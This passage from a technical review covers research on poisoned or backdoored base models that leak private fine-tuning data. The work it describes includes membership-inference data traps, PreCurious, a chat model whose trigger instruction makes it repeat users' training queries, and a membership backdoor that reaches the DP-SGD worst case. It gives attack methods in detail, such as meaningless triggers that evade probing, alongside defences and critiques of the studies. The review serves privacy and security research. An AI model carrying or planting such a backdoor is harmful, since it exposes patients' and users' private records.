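| ClinicalBERT | Made-up diagnoses in hospital notes | 56.0% | 91.0% |

The most striking result is on ai4Privacy, where the attack on the unpoisoned model already did well on average, with an AUC of 0.860, but could identify hardly anyone with confidence. Lowering the loss on every target in advance gives them all a similar starting point, which may help a single threshold work for all of them, as mislabelled copies did for images.

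The language results look stronger than they would in most real cases, because Wen and colleagues inserted each canary ten times. A patient's details may well occur ten times in a hospital's files, but many secrets occur only once. The lowest false-positive rate reported is also 1%. At the ai4Privacy rates, an attacker who tested all 100,000 adults in a town where 1,000 were members would make 874 correct accusations and 990 false ones. False accusations are less of a problem for an attacker who starts with a short list of likely members.

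The gain also depends on the honest baseline, which has varied more than the attack's results. The preprint put the medical baseline at 2.4% instead of 56.0%, with 93.3% for the tampered model. Attacks on honest models have also improved since then. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base only at the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Without tampering, this method found 14.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where earlier methods found 1.8%. With this test as the baseline, part of the advantage that Wen and colleagues measured might disappear, although the test might also do better on tampered models.

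The attack worked on eight other models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. Larger models generally leaked more, with one exception. It also still worked well after 20,000 steps of fine-tuning. (The paper's account of the trend contradicts itself: it reports slightly less leakage with fewer steps, then takes this as a sign that longer training makes the model forget the backdoor.)

### Records the attacker didn't target

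Wen and colleagues lowered the loss on 500 canaries from the ai4Privacy dataset, then tested others that they had not targeted. They found 66.4% of those at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 87.4% of the targets and 4.9% with an honest model. (The paper prints these as 0.664%, 0.874% and 0.049%, but its tables show that they are fractions.)

As Li and colleagues point out, this makes it much less of an obstacle that an attacker has to know exact records in advance. Someone who wants to expose a hospital's patients might only need a few hundred records in the same format. The paper doesn't explain the effect. One possibility is that the model learns the format from the targets, so that when it is fine-tuned on a new record, it has little left to learn except the private details. If so, the share of members found should rise with the number of targets, and it did.

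### LoRA, quantization and restricted outputs

The attacker can't choose how the victim fine-tunes or serves the model, so Wen and colleagues repeated the test under other conditions. They used GPT-Neo and the ai4Privacy canaries except where the table lists another model.

| What the victim does | Members found at 1% false positives, honest base model | The same, tampered base model |
|---|---|---|
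| Trains every weight | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Adds random noise to the word representations in training (NEFTune) | 4.8% | 72.5% |
| Uses LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| Uses QLoRA, 8-bit | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Uses QLoRA, 4-bit | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Trains only the final layer (CLIP on ImageNet) | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| Quantizes the finished model to 8 bits | 4.9% | 69.6% |
| Quantizes the finished model to 4 bits | 4.5% | 15.0% |
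| Reveals only the five most probable tokens | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Watermarks the output | 4.8% | 71.3% |

LoRA cut the attack's success by more than half. This fits the explanation above, because the attack on language models relies on fine-tuning to erase the non-members, and LoRA changes the model less. Still, LoRA on a poisoned model leaked over six times as much as full fine-tuning on an unpoisoned one. QLoRA nearly stopped the attack at this false-positive rate, but the AUC with the 8-bit version was 0.837, against 0.605 for the unpoisoned model, so the fine-tuned model still retained some of the signal.

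Compressing the finished model to four bits also helped, but it raised the loss on ordinary text from 3.19 to 3.58, a much larger drop in quality than any of the fine-tuning methods caused.

Before settling on the loss as a signal of membership, Wen and colleagues tried to find one in the weights. They fine-tuned pairs of ClinicalBERT models, one with a target record and one with a different record, and looked for weights that changed a lot only when the target was present. Each pair had between one and two million such weights, but fewer than 50 were the same across seven pairs, and a different comparison record gave a set with no overlap. Which weights changed depended on random choices during training, such as which token to hide from the model, so an attacker who can't control those choices would learn nothing from the weights that changed. Data traps avoid this problem because the attacker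 builds the part of the model that will store the record.

### PreCurious: choosing how close the model is to memorizing

Most attackers won't have a list of the victim's likely records. Liu and colleagues assume only that the attacker has other data of the same kind, such as one hospital's notes when the victim is another hospital. They describe several ways a victim could end up with the poisoned model: mistyping the name of the intended model, automatically installing a fake newer version, or downloading from a hacked repository.

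When a language model trains on a new kind of text, it first learns what the texts have in common, such as vocabulary and layout. After that, it can lower its loss mainly by memorizing individual records. The attacker can't change the victim's data but can choose how much of this shared structure the base model has already learned when the victim starts training. The best choice for the attacker depends on when the victim stops training.

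If the victim trains for a fixed number of passes, the attacker wants the base model to have already done most of the general learning, so that the victim's training mostly memorizes its examples. The basic method is to fine-tune every weight on the attacker's own data before releasing the model.

If the victim stops training once the model is good enough, the attacker wants the model to learn slowly, because a head start would only end training sooner. Suppose a company trains until its model reaches a certain score on held-out text. A clean model might need five passes over the data and a poisoned one twelve, so the poisoned model reaches the same score after training on every record twelve times instead of five. Liu and colleagues create this lag by tuning the model on similar data and then multiplying some of the weights in its attention layers by 0.1.

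#### Using the instructions that come with the model

A published model usually comes with a page of advice on how to fine-tune it. PreCurious treats this page as part of the attack. An attacker who recommends a stopping rule and a fine-tuning method knows what many users will do, and can prepare the weights accordingly. The advice doesn't have to look strange, because an ordinary recommendation to use adapters for 20 passes is enough. (Adapters here are small trainable layers that the victim inserts between the frozen original ones.)

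An attacker who knows that the victim will use adapters can use a more aggressive version of the head start, called anti-freezing. The victim will freeze the original weights and train the adapters, so the attacker first inserts adapters with random values, freezes them, and trains the original weights. When the victim later inserts new random adapters, the model already fits that kind of text at the first training step. The victim's random values differ from the attacker's, but this had little effect.

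Anti-freezing helped only slightly when measured. In a test on emails with a simple loss threshold, the AUC was 55.0% for an unpoisoned model, 55.3% with the basic method and 55.6% with anti-freezing. Anti-freezing shouldn't help at all with standard LoRA, because training starts from exactly the base model.

#### Membership results

The attacker decides whether x was in the fine-tuning data by computing

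loss of the fine-tuned model on x − loss of a reference model on x

A very negative result suggests membership. The reference corrects for easy texts, as LiRA's shadow models do. The publisher has a nearly ideal reference, because the released model is the victim's model before it was trained on the private data. Liu and colleagues found that the released model, or one slightly better than it, worked best as the reference. Those 55% figures come from attacks without a reference. PreCurious therefore mainly helps the publisher of the released model, and is of little use to anyone else who sees only the victim's losses.

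The main tests used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned for 20 passes on Enron emails, medical papers from PubMed, or the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly financial news. Liu and colleagues divided each dataset equally among the victim, the attacker and the non-members used for testing. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%, first for the honest GPT-2 and then for the PreCurious version. The attack on the honest model also used a reference model trained on the attacker's share of the data.

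| Fine-tuning method | Enron | PubMed | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 14.2% → 30.2% | 90.2% → 100% | 66.5% → 100% |
| Adapters | 8.5% → 16.2% | 11.5% → 92.3% | 16.6% → 96.8% |
| LoRA | 3.1% → 17.4% | 26.6% → 52.7% | 36.7% → 98.0% |
| Bias terms only | 4.6% → 3.9% | 2.0% → 6.7% | 6.0% → 50.7% |

Earlier research had suggested that training few parameters protects privacy, and on honest base models, LoRA and adapters did leak less than full fine-tuning on all three datasets. But the protection depends on the base model. On Enron and the Penn Treebank, LoRA on a PreCurious model leaked more than full fine-tuning on an honest one. Larger versions of GPT-2 gave similar results with only five passes. When the 774-million-parameter version was fine-tuned with adapters, the attack found 29.3% of members on Enron, up from 6.4%.

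The claims in the paper's abstract are bigger than this. It reports that the share of members found with adapters rose 8-fold, 131-fold and 36-fold on the three datasets, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. But the steps between the paper's printed percentages imply only about 670 test records for Enron, 2,100 for PubMed and 350 for the Penn Treebank, which are too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000. In practice, the figures count the members whose scores beat every non-member's, so one unusual non-member could change them greatly. The results at a 1% false-positive rate are more reliable, and they include one case (Enron with bias terms only) where the attack slightly reduced the leak.

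Common precautions didn't remove the advantage. With weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero to limit overfitting, the attack still found 86% of Enron members at a 10% false-positive rate, compared with 38% for an unpoisoned model. Removing repeated passages from the Penn Treebank reduced the leakage, but a PreCurious model trained on the cleaned data still leaked more than an unpoisoned model trained on the original.

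The evidence on early stopping is thinner. Plots for Enron and the Penn Treebank show that a lagging model can leak more than an unpoisoned one of the same final quality, so the victim ends up with a model that either performs poorly or leaks. However, the attacker had to shrink different weights for adapters and for LoRA, and shrinking the weights of an ordinary GPT-2 without first tuning it on similar data worked less well. Early stopping is probably still better than training for a fixed 20 passes, but it doesn't limit how often the model sees each record when someone else has chosen the starting point.

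#### Extraction results

Liu and colleagues also tried to extract text from the fine-tuned models. In one test, they prompted a model with phrases common in the attacker's data, generated 1,000 samples, kept the 100 that looked most like training text, and measured how much of that text also appeared in the victim's data. The victim had trained adapters on the Penn Treebank with very strict differential privacy (ε = 0.05).

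| Length of matching sequence | Honest base model | PreCurious |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 65.7% | 91.8% |
| 5 tokens | 39.2% | 57.9% |
| 10 tokens | 37.1% | 39.4% |
| 50 tokens | 20.9% | 18.1% |

The gain is large for two-token sequences but disappears by 50 tokens. Two tokens rarely reveal a secret, and a model tuned on similar news articles will produce more of the right short phrases anyway. The figures also barely changed when Liu and colleagues relaxed ε to 8, which suggests most of the matches came from general knowledge of the genre rather than from memorizing the victim's records.

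Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover particular email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron data. The attacker tuned the released model on the victim's dataset with those details masked. They argue that this is realistic because hospitals and researchers publish de-identified text, and someone may later train on the originals. With ε = 0.05, they recovered three email addresses from the PreCurious model and none from an unpoisoned one. They counted an address as recovered if its estimated exposure was above about 47 bits, the maximum for a ten-letter secret.

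Three addresses is a small result for an attacker who already has everything else in the dataset. Such strict training should leave almost no trace of a single record, so some of the addresses may have been guessable from a name in the masked text, or may have appeared in many records, since repetition weakens the protection. The warning about de-identified data is still reasonable, because masking a secret leaves the words around it, which an attacker needs to search for the secret.

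### Attacker knowledge and visibility

The attacks differ in what the publisher has to know beforehand and in what a careful victim could see before training starts.

| Base model | What the attacker needs in advance | What the victim could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss raised on targets (CLIP) | The target records, and similar data to keep the model useful | Slightly lower accuracy, and very high losses on some private records |
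| Loss lowered on targets (language models) | The target records, or others in the same format, and ordinary text | A model that already knows some private records |
| Head start (PreCurious) | A dataset of the same kind | A model that is unusually good at this kind of text |
| Lagging start (PreCurious) | A dataset of the same kind, the fine-tuning method and the stopping rule | A model that is unusually bad at this kind of text |

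Ordinary quality checks would seldom catch the tampering by Wen and colleagues. It lowered CLIP's accuracy after fine-tuning by less than one percentage point on all three image datasets, and GPT-Neo's average score on six standard benchmarks from 55.9 to 54.5. Before fine-tuning, the tampered ClinicalBERT had a loss of 1.48 on hospital notes, much better than the original's 4.52. With CLIP, though, settings that left the model more accurate, and so made the tampering harder to notice, also weakened the attack.

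A company could detect the attack by running its private records through the base model before fine-tuning and comparing the losses with those of an official copy. The tampering only works if it makes the losses on some of the targeted records abnormal. If a newly downloaded model can already predict a patient's diagnosis, the company has good reason to stop.

PreCurious leaves nothing like this to find, because the attacker never uses the victim's records. Liu and colleagues found that the basic version of the released model could complete ten tokens of an Enron email in the victim's data 4.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the unpoisoned GPT-2. A membership test on the released models was no better than guessing. They also made a less noticeable version by restoring the last part of the network to its original weights. With adapters, this version found 7.6% of members on Enron and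 2.7% on PubMed at a false-positive rate of 1%, fewer than the attack found on an unpoisoned model. It kept a clear advantage only on the Penn Treebank.

That extra disguise seems unnecessary, because the basic version of PreCurious only tunes a general model on medical text and publishes the result, as honest developers do every day. It even gives the victim a better model. With adapters, perplexity (a measure of error, so lower is better) on held-out Enron emails was 17.2 instead of 19.8. Inspecting the weights could not distinguish malicious publishers from helpful ones, because the two differ only in whether they later use the released model as a reference to test for members. A victim who trains a specialised model for as many passes as they would a general one may therefore leak more data even if nobody intended it.

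Both attacks need more than generated text from the finished model. Wen and colleagues use its probabilities, and Liu and colleagues use its loss on a chosen record. Showing only the five most probable tokens halved the success of Wen and colleagues' attack. Neither paper tests membership inference through a chatbot that returns only text.

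## Backdoored language models that repeat their fine-tuning queries (from 2025)

A publisher can train a base model to repeat the data it is later fine-tuned on, and may then recover whole records with only chat access to the fine-tuned model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed this in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, which they posted in 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026. They tampered with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned each on 5,000 records, and recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. But when Furukawa and Oprea repeated the attack in 2026 on mathematics and coding data, they recovered between 0.2% and 4.5%.

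A query here is the user's side of a conversation. In a clinic's data, that is where patients describe their symptoms.

### How the backdoor works

A chat model trains on each conversation as one text, with markers between the user's turn and the assistant's. If the loss covers the whole text, the model learns to predict the users' questions as well as the answers, although a chatbot never needs to write the questions. The attack needs the loss to cover the queries, and it failed when the victim trained only on the answers. Zhang and colleagues used TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, which by default computed the loss on every token. According to a 2026 guide to the library's *SFT Trainer*, the default depends on the data format. The loss skips the prompts if they are stored in a separate field from the answers, but it covers everything if each conversation is a single list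 of messages.

Memorizing the queries isn't enough, because a public chatbot writes only the assistant's turns. If someone asks an ordinary model to repeat a question from its training data, it usually makes one up, answers some other question or apologises. The backdoor gives the attacker a way to bring the memorized queries into the assistant's turn:

1. The provider starts with an ordinary set of conversations. For many of the queries, it adds an example in which a special instruction gives the query's first word and the correct answer is the query itself.
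2. The provider publishes the model, and a victim fine-tunes it on private conversations.
3. The attacker sends the same instruction to the victim's chatbot, which now answers with the victim's queries.

The third step is surprising because the provider trained the model to repeat the provider's own queries. Zhang and colleagues explain it using queries that begin with "Please". In the user's turn, a fine-tuned model assigned a 30% probability to "give" as the next word and 16% to "provide". Given the special instruction, the backdoored model produced those words in the assistant's turn 32% and 17% of the time, while a model without the backdoor produced them 42% and 6% of the time. The KL divergence between the next-word distributions in the two turns, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

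The same thing happened with several other opening words. The backdoor seems to teach the model a general rule of writing whatever it predicts a user would write. Once fine-tuning changes those predictions, the instruction produces different queries. Fewer than 0.3% of the victims' queries were also in the provider's data, so the model can't simply have been repeating that data.

### Supervised and reinforcement-learning versions

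The instruction includes an opening word so that the attacker can choose what to extract. For example, an attacker who wants queries about web pages can ask for ones that begin with an HTML tag. Opening words are also easy to guess, since the roughly 50,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset, begin with only 797 different words.

In the supervised version, Zhang and colleagues mixed 5,000 ordinary conversations with 4,432 examples that paired the instruction with the correct query. They added 400 examples with words that began none of the queries and gave a fixed apology as the correct answer, which teaches the model to refuse when it has nothing to repeat.

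The other version uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same instruction, a formula scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A correct refusal scores 1. Any other answer r gets a score based on the query x that it matches for longest from the beginning:

score = 2|p| / (|x| + |r|)

Here |x| and |r| are the lengths in tokens and |p| is the length of the matching opening. If the query and the answer are both 12 tokens long and the first six tokens match, the score is 0.5. If only the second token is wrong, the score is 0.08, because the matching opening is just one token long.

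Zhang and colleagues also used this score, which they call the match ratio, to test the finished attack. They fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a set of general instructions, or on Finance, which mixes general instructions with financial questions. The table shows the average match ratio over ten answers for each opening word, when the attacker knows which words are real.

| Model | Data | No backdoor | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
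|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Dolly | 11.6% | 25.3% | 25.1% |
| | Finance | 8.9% | 20.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Dolly | 13.4% | 29.8% | 33.2% |
| | Finance | 18.6% | 40.9% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Dolly | 14.4% | 43.3% | 38.5% |
| | Finance | 19.5% | 37.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Dolly | 18.7% | 49.2% | not tested |
| | Finance | 23.7% | 47.6% | not tested |

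Reinforcement learning helped in some cases and hurt in others, so an attacker could reasonably skip it. Within each model family, the larger model leaked more. A victim would have little reason to suspect the base model, because its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about a point of the untampered model's, and its score for following instructions rose slightly.

### Guessing the opening words and judging the answers

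A real attacker doesn't know how the victim's queries begin. Zhang and colleagues made a list of 1,386 opening words from public datasets and tried the most common ones first. To judge whether a word w really begins any of the victim's queries, they sampled many answers and computed

score(w) = α · (1 − share of refusals) + (1 − α) · (share of the most common answer)

The second part is there because a model is more likely to repeat a query it has memorized than one it invents. The researchers set α to 0.6 and accepted words that scored above 0.6. A word therefore always passes if the model never refuses it. If the model refuses 10% of the time, a single answer has to make up more than 15% of the samples for the word to pass.

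Given equal numbers of real and false opening words, this test classified 73% to 82% correctly on Dolly and 68% to 76% on Finance. Its accuracy was usually above 90% for the most common words, which matter most. But the test is sensitive to the threshold. For one model, raising it from 0.6 to 0.65 cut the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.44.

The attacker then takes 2,000 samples for each accepted word. With the 50 most common words, this takes up to 100,000 samples, which was enough to recover more than half the queries in many of the tests. Trying up to 300 words added little. The best result was 76.3%, or about 3,800 queries. When the attacker instead knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, the attack recovered 94.9% of the queries from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but this took 200 samples for each query, or a million in all.

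Much of the extraction depends on the backdoor. With 15,000 samples, the attacker recovered 39.6% of the Dolly queries from the backdoored 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper reports both 5.0% and 9.1% for the same model without the backdoor.

The opening words were partly known in the Dolly tests, because Dolly was one of the three public datasets used to build the list. The 50 most common words began 88.5% of the Dolly queries and 96.4% of the Finance ones. When Zhang and colleagues left Dolly out and used only the top 30 words, those words began 63.6% and 44.3%. Part of the drop comes from using fewer words, but an attacker with a worse list would probably recover less than 76%.

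An attacker who can't guess the words could use a version of the backdoor that doesn't need them. This version recovered 41.3% of the Dolly queries with 15,000 samples, slightly more than the standard one, but the attacker couldn't choose which kind of query to extract.

The scoring rule also applies only to opening words. Zhang and colleagues count every answer to an accepted opening word as an extracted query, and many of these answers are wrong. An attacker could give more weight to answers that recur, but the researchers did not measure how well this would separate real queries from invented ones.

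The attacker also needs to know that a chatbot comes from the tampered model. Many developers name their base model. In case they don't, the provider can add about 50 training examples that teach the model to answer one meaningless string with another. After the victim's fine-tuning, the Qwen model still gave the expected reply 99% of the time and the Llama model 81%, while models without these examples never did.

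### Why probing and longer training don't remove it

A cautious developer could ask the fine-tuned model for its training queries and check whether it repeats them suspiciously well. The developer doesn't know the attacker's exact instruction but can try similar ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this check on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Dolly. They also tested a second backdoor whose trigger was a meaningless string followed by the opening word.

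| Backdoor | What the tester sends | Queries recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | The attacker's plain-language instruction | 9.1% |
| None | A reworded instruction | 4.6% |
| Plain-language trigger | The trigger | 39.6% |
| Plain-language trigger | A reworded instruction | 26.7% |
| Meaningless trigger | The trigger | 35.9% |
| Meaningless trigger | A reworded instruction | 6.2% |

Probing exposes the plain-language backdoor because the model also responds to similar requests, but it misses the meaningless one almost completely. The attacker loses very little by using a meaningless trigger, and the developer has no practical way to search for it because any string can be a trigger.

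Further training often weakens a backdoor, but here it made the leak worse. The average match ratio was 10.5% after one pass over the victim's data, 18.1% after three, 44.2% after five and 62.9% after ten. Each pass strengthens the model's memory of the queries. Zhang and colleagues think the backdoor survives because its instruction is so unlike the victim's data that training on those data hardly affects it. (Their main tests give 29.8% for the same model after five passes, so the exact figures depend on the run.)

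Fine-tuning with LoRA and compressing the finished model to 8 bits had little effect on the attack. Unlike Wen and colleagues' membership attack, which LoRA weakened, this attack depends on the base model's behaviour surviving fine-tuning.

Safety training didn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals to the victim's data. The Llama model then refused 11.9% of the extraction requests, up from 1.8%, but an attacker could take more samples and discard the refusals. DP-SGD stopped the extraction but greatly reduced accuracy.

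They dismiss most other backdoor defences without testing them. Some defences look for a trigger in ordinary inputs, but this attack doesn't modify those. Others make the model unlearn a known trigger, but the developer doesn't know the trigger. Another approach blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean one, and they argue that no suitable clean model would be available. That argument is less convincing when someone has tampered with a well-known model whose official version anyone can download.

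### The 2026 rerun

Furukawa and Oprea repeated the attack to compare it with their own poisoning attack. As in the original, about 49% of the provider's training data served the backdoor (the share used in the supervised version), the victim's loss covered the queries, and the main datasets had about 5,000 records. They used the mathematics and coding datasets from their own attack and the Finance data from the original study. The table shows the share of queries recovered almost word for word, first from an ordinary base model after fine-tuning and then from a backdoored one.

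| Model | OpenMathInstruct | AceReason | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% → 3.89% | 1.19% → 0.99% | 2.22% → 1.04% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% → 0.53% | 1.90% → 2.21% | 2.16% → 2.34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% → 2.30% | 1.84% → 0.22% | 2.04% → 1.16% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% → 2.22% | 1.21% → 4.52% | 3.06% → 5.74% |

In half of the eight tests on mathematics and coding, the backdoored model leaked less than the ordinary one. This comparison understates the backdoor's effect, because Furukawa and Oprea asked the ordinary models for questions on particular topics. In a separate test, they asked the ordinary 7- and 8-billion-parameter models for questions with particular opening words, as the original attack does, and these models leaked only 0.3% to 1.3%. The backdoored model leaked more than that in three of the four cases.

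The rerun's figures are still far below the original's 76.3%. The definition of a match doesn't explain the gap, because the original counted only exact copies, while the rerun also accepted small changes in wording, which should have raised its figures.

The choice of data explains little. Long queries are harder to reproduce, and the average query has 64 tokens in OpenMathInstruct and 170 in AceReason. But the Finance queries average only 12 tokens, and the rerun also did badly on those, which Zhang and colleagues had used too. They had also tried the attack on 5,000 mathematics problems from a dataset called MATH, and the average match ratio for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 40.9%, the same as on Finance.

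#### How many samples the attacker took

The number of samples explains much more. The original took 2,000 samples for each accepted opening word, and the rerun averaged about 100. On Finance, Furukawa and Oprea had about 20,000 samples for 200 opening words. Their method takes 50 samples per word in each round and then drops the least promising fifth of the words. If they queried the backdoored model this way, the samples ran out in the third round, and no word got more than 150.

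In the public list of opening words, about 10% of queries begin with "What". If Finance is similar, about 500 of its 5,000 queries begin with "What", and 150 samples can recover at most 150 of them. The 50 most common opening words cover nearly all of the data, so most of the samples would have gone to words that begin hardly any queries.

Under the rerun's method, the 50 most common words would have received between 3,000 and 7,000 samples. In the original 15,000-sample test on Dolly, the attacker found a new query about once every eight samples. At that rate, the rerun should have recovered roughly 8% to 18% of the Finance queries, but it recovered 1.0% to 5.7%. Too few samples could therefore explain most, but probably not all, of the fall from 76%.

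A larger test on OpenMathInstruct supports this. With ten times as many samples, the backdoor recovered less than the 19.3% that Furukawa and Oprea's own attack recovered from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The original study recovered far more, 39.6%, from a model of the same size on Dolly with only 15,000 samples.

#### How the victim trained the model

The rest of the gap may come from the fine-tuning, which made three passes over the victim's data in the rerun and five in the original. In the original study, the average match ratio after three passes was less than half the ratio after five, and not far above the 13.4% for a model without a backdoor.

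However, the rerun's victim also used batches of 8 records instead of 48, so its three passes took about 1,900 updates, compared with about 520 for the original's five passes. Both used the same learning rate. The extra updates could have strengthened the model's memory of the queries or weakened the backdoor. The evidence that fine-tuning leaves the backdoor intact comes from runs of at most about 1,040 updates, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive 1,900.

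The two studies also started from different models. Zhang and colleagues added the backdoor while teaching pretrained models to follow instructions. Furukawa and Oprea added it to models that already followed instructions, which may have been harder to change. Neither study tested the same model with and without earlier instruction training, so the effect of that training is unknown. The models also differed in size. Furukawa and Oprea's largest had 14 billion parameters, and the original attack worked best on one with 32 billion.

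## What differential privacy guarantees when the base model is hostile

In several of the tests described so far, DP-SGD stopped an attack but badly damaged the model. It is still the only defence tested there with a proven limit on leakage, and that limit holds even if the attacker made the base model. A larger ε allows more leakage. Many developers have chosen large values, partly because they believed no realistic attacker could come close to the limit. In 2024, Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker who publishes the base model can come close to it.

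### How DP-SGD works

At each step of training, DP-SGD does the following.

1. The program puts each record in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
3. It adds up these clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
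4. It divides the result by the expected batch size, qN, where N is the number of records, and moves the weights a small step.

In symbols:

θ(new) = θ(old) − (η / qN) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise), where clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Removing one patient's record changes the sum by at most C. If σ is 1, this change is no larger than the typical noise in the same direction, so someone who sees the noisy sum can't reliably tell whether the record contributed. Random batches also help, because with q = 0.01 the record is used in only about one step in a hundred. Composition theorems bound what all the steps together can reveal, which gives ε and δ for the whole run.

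### Why tampered weights and poisoned data don't weaken the proof

The argument for a single step relies only on the clipping limit and the amount of noise. It therefore holds for any weights, including those of a hostile base model and those at every later step. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, note that an attacker can choose the starting weights without affecting the guarantee. The loss function doesn't matter either, because clipping limits the size of each gradient whatever loss produced it.

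The definition of DP also covers poisoned datasets. In the ship example, mislabelled copies made the genuine record's gradient 9,800 times as large. The proof already assumes that a record's gradient has the maximum size C whenever the record is in a batch, so poisoning can bring the actual leakage closer to the limit but not above it. Both datasets that the definition compares contain the attacker's copies, so the copies don't count as repetitions of the victim's record.

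The guarantee covers only what fine-tuning reveals, so it doesn't protect a patient whose record was already in the base model's pretraining data. It also requires each gradient to depend on a single record, which rules out ordinary batch normalization because it mixes the records in a batch. Finally, the code must be correct, and Annamalai and De Cristofaro cite several DP-SGD implementations with bugs that broke the guarantee.

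Even honest developers sometimes report an ε that nobody has proved. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a common shortcut in which developers shuffle the data into fixed batches but calculate ε as if they had drawn each batch at random.

### How much an attacker can learn at a given ε

The definition of DP gives two limits on membership inference. One, introduced earlier, is TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. The other comes from applying the definition to the answer "non-member". An attack gives that answer for non-members with probability 1 − FPR and for members with probability 1 − TPR, so

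1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

No attack can exceed either limit, so the smaller one applies. At ε = 8, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the first limit is above 100% and the second is 99.97%, so the definition allows an almost perfect attack.

DP-SGD itself allows less than that, because these limits cover every possible method with the same ε and δ, and DP-SGD adds a particular kind of noise. If every batch contains the whole dataset, the attacker's problem is equivalent to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The limit is then

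TPR ≤ Φ(μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Annamalai and De Cristofaro give the formula that links μ to ε and δ. The table applies it with δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| ε | μ | Most members an attack can find, from ε alone | Most members an attack can find, with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
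| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 7.7% |

With random batches, the last column is only an approximation, and Modi and colleagues warn that treating it as exact can give wrong results. It is still a better guide to DP-SGD than the 99.97% figure. In the town with 100,000 adults and 1,000 members, the best possible attack at ε = 8 would correctly accuse about 77 people and wrongly accuse 99. At ε = 1, it would correctly accuse two or three and still wrongly accuse 99.

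### Why developers accepted large values of ε

The main reason was accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite results on CIFAR-10 in which the best model with ε ≈ 1 was 60% accurate, while accuracy above 80% required ε ≈ 8. Without differential privacy, the best models exceed 99%. Feng and Tramèr cite a federated learning system in commercial use with ε above 8.

Developers could also argue that the proof was too pessimistic. It assumes that the attacker sees the noisy weights after every step, whereas a company normally releases only the final model. Researchers tested this by auditing DP-SGD. An auditor trains models with and without a chosen record, attacks them, and uses the results to calculate a lower limit on the true ε:

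ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, recounts that Nasr and colleagues were the first to measure leakage that matched the theoretical limit, in 2021, but their attacker saw every training step and used an artificial worst-case dataset. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) also matched the limit on natural datasets with only two training runs, though the attacker still saw every update. Measured leakage was much lower when attackers saw only the final model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro report earlier estimates of about 2 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, at a theoretical ε of 8.

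An audit gives only a lower limit on leakage, so these figures could be low either because the final model leaks little or because the attacks were weak. The audits also started from ordinary weights, which a hostile publisher has no reason to supply.

### A membership backdoor that reaches the worst case

The worst case in the differential privacy proof is a record that changes one part of the model as much as clipping allows, while no other record changes that part. Feng and Tramèr built a base model in which this happens at every training step that includes a chosen target record.

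The publisher prepares one unit, h₁, just before the final layer. Its output is large for the target and zero for every other input. The victim freezes the layers that compute h₁ and trains the final layer. The gradient for the weight from unit k to class j is

hₖ · (sⱼ − yⱼ)

where sⱼ is the probability the model gives to class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For every other record, h₁ is zero, so the gradient for its weights is also zero. For the target, the large signal makes the model almost certain of a wrong class. The gradient then falls almost entirely on two of the weights from h₁, one leading to the wrong class and one to the correct class. After clipping, they receive +C/√2 and −C/√2.

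The attacker queries the model with the target before and after fine-tuning. The other units in that layer are zero for the target, so the change in the scores of those two classes reveals how far the two weights have moved. The attacker does not need access to the weights, but the service must return raw scores.

#### How close the attack comes to the limit

This backdoor reveals membership with certainty unless training uses DP, in which case the attacker has to distinguish the target's repeated pushes from the accumulated noise. At ε = 8, Feng and Tramèr trained on CIFAR-10 for 156 passes with batches of about 500, or roughly 15,600 steps. With C and σ both 1, the target's pushes add up to about 156. The noise partly cancels out, so its typical total is √15,600, or about 125. Membership therefore shifts the result by about 1.25 standard deviations.

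Feng and Tramèr calculated a lower bound on the true ε from these distributions. It was 64% of the theoretical value at ε = 1, and 72% to 73% at ε = 3, 5 and 8. When the victim trained the last three layers, it was 72% at ε = 3. These figures assume that the target's whole gradient falls on the chosen weights. Feng and Tramèr measured about 97%, which lowers the results slightly.

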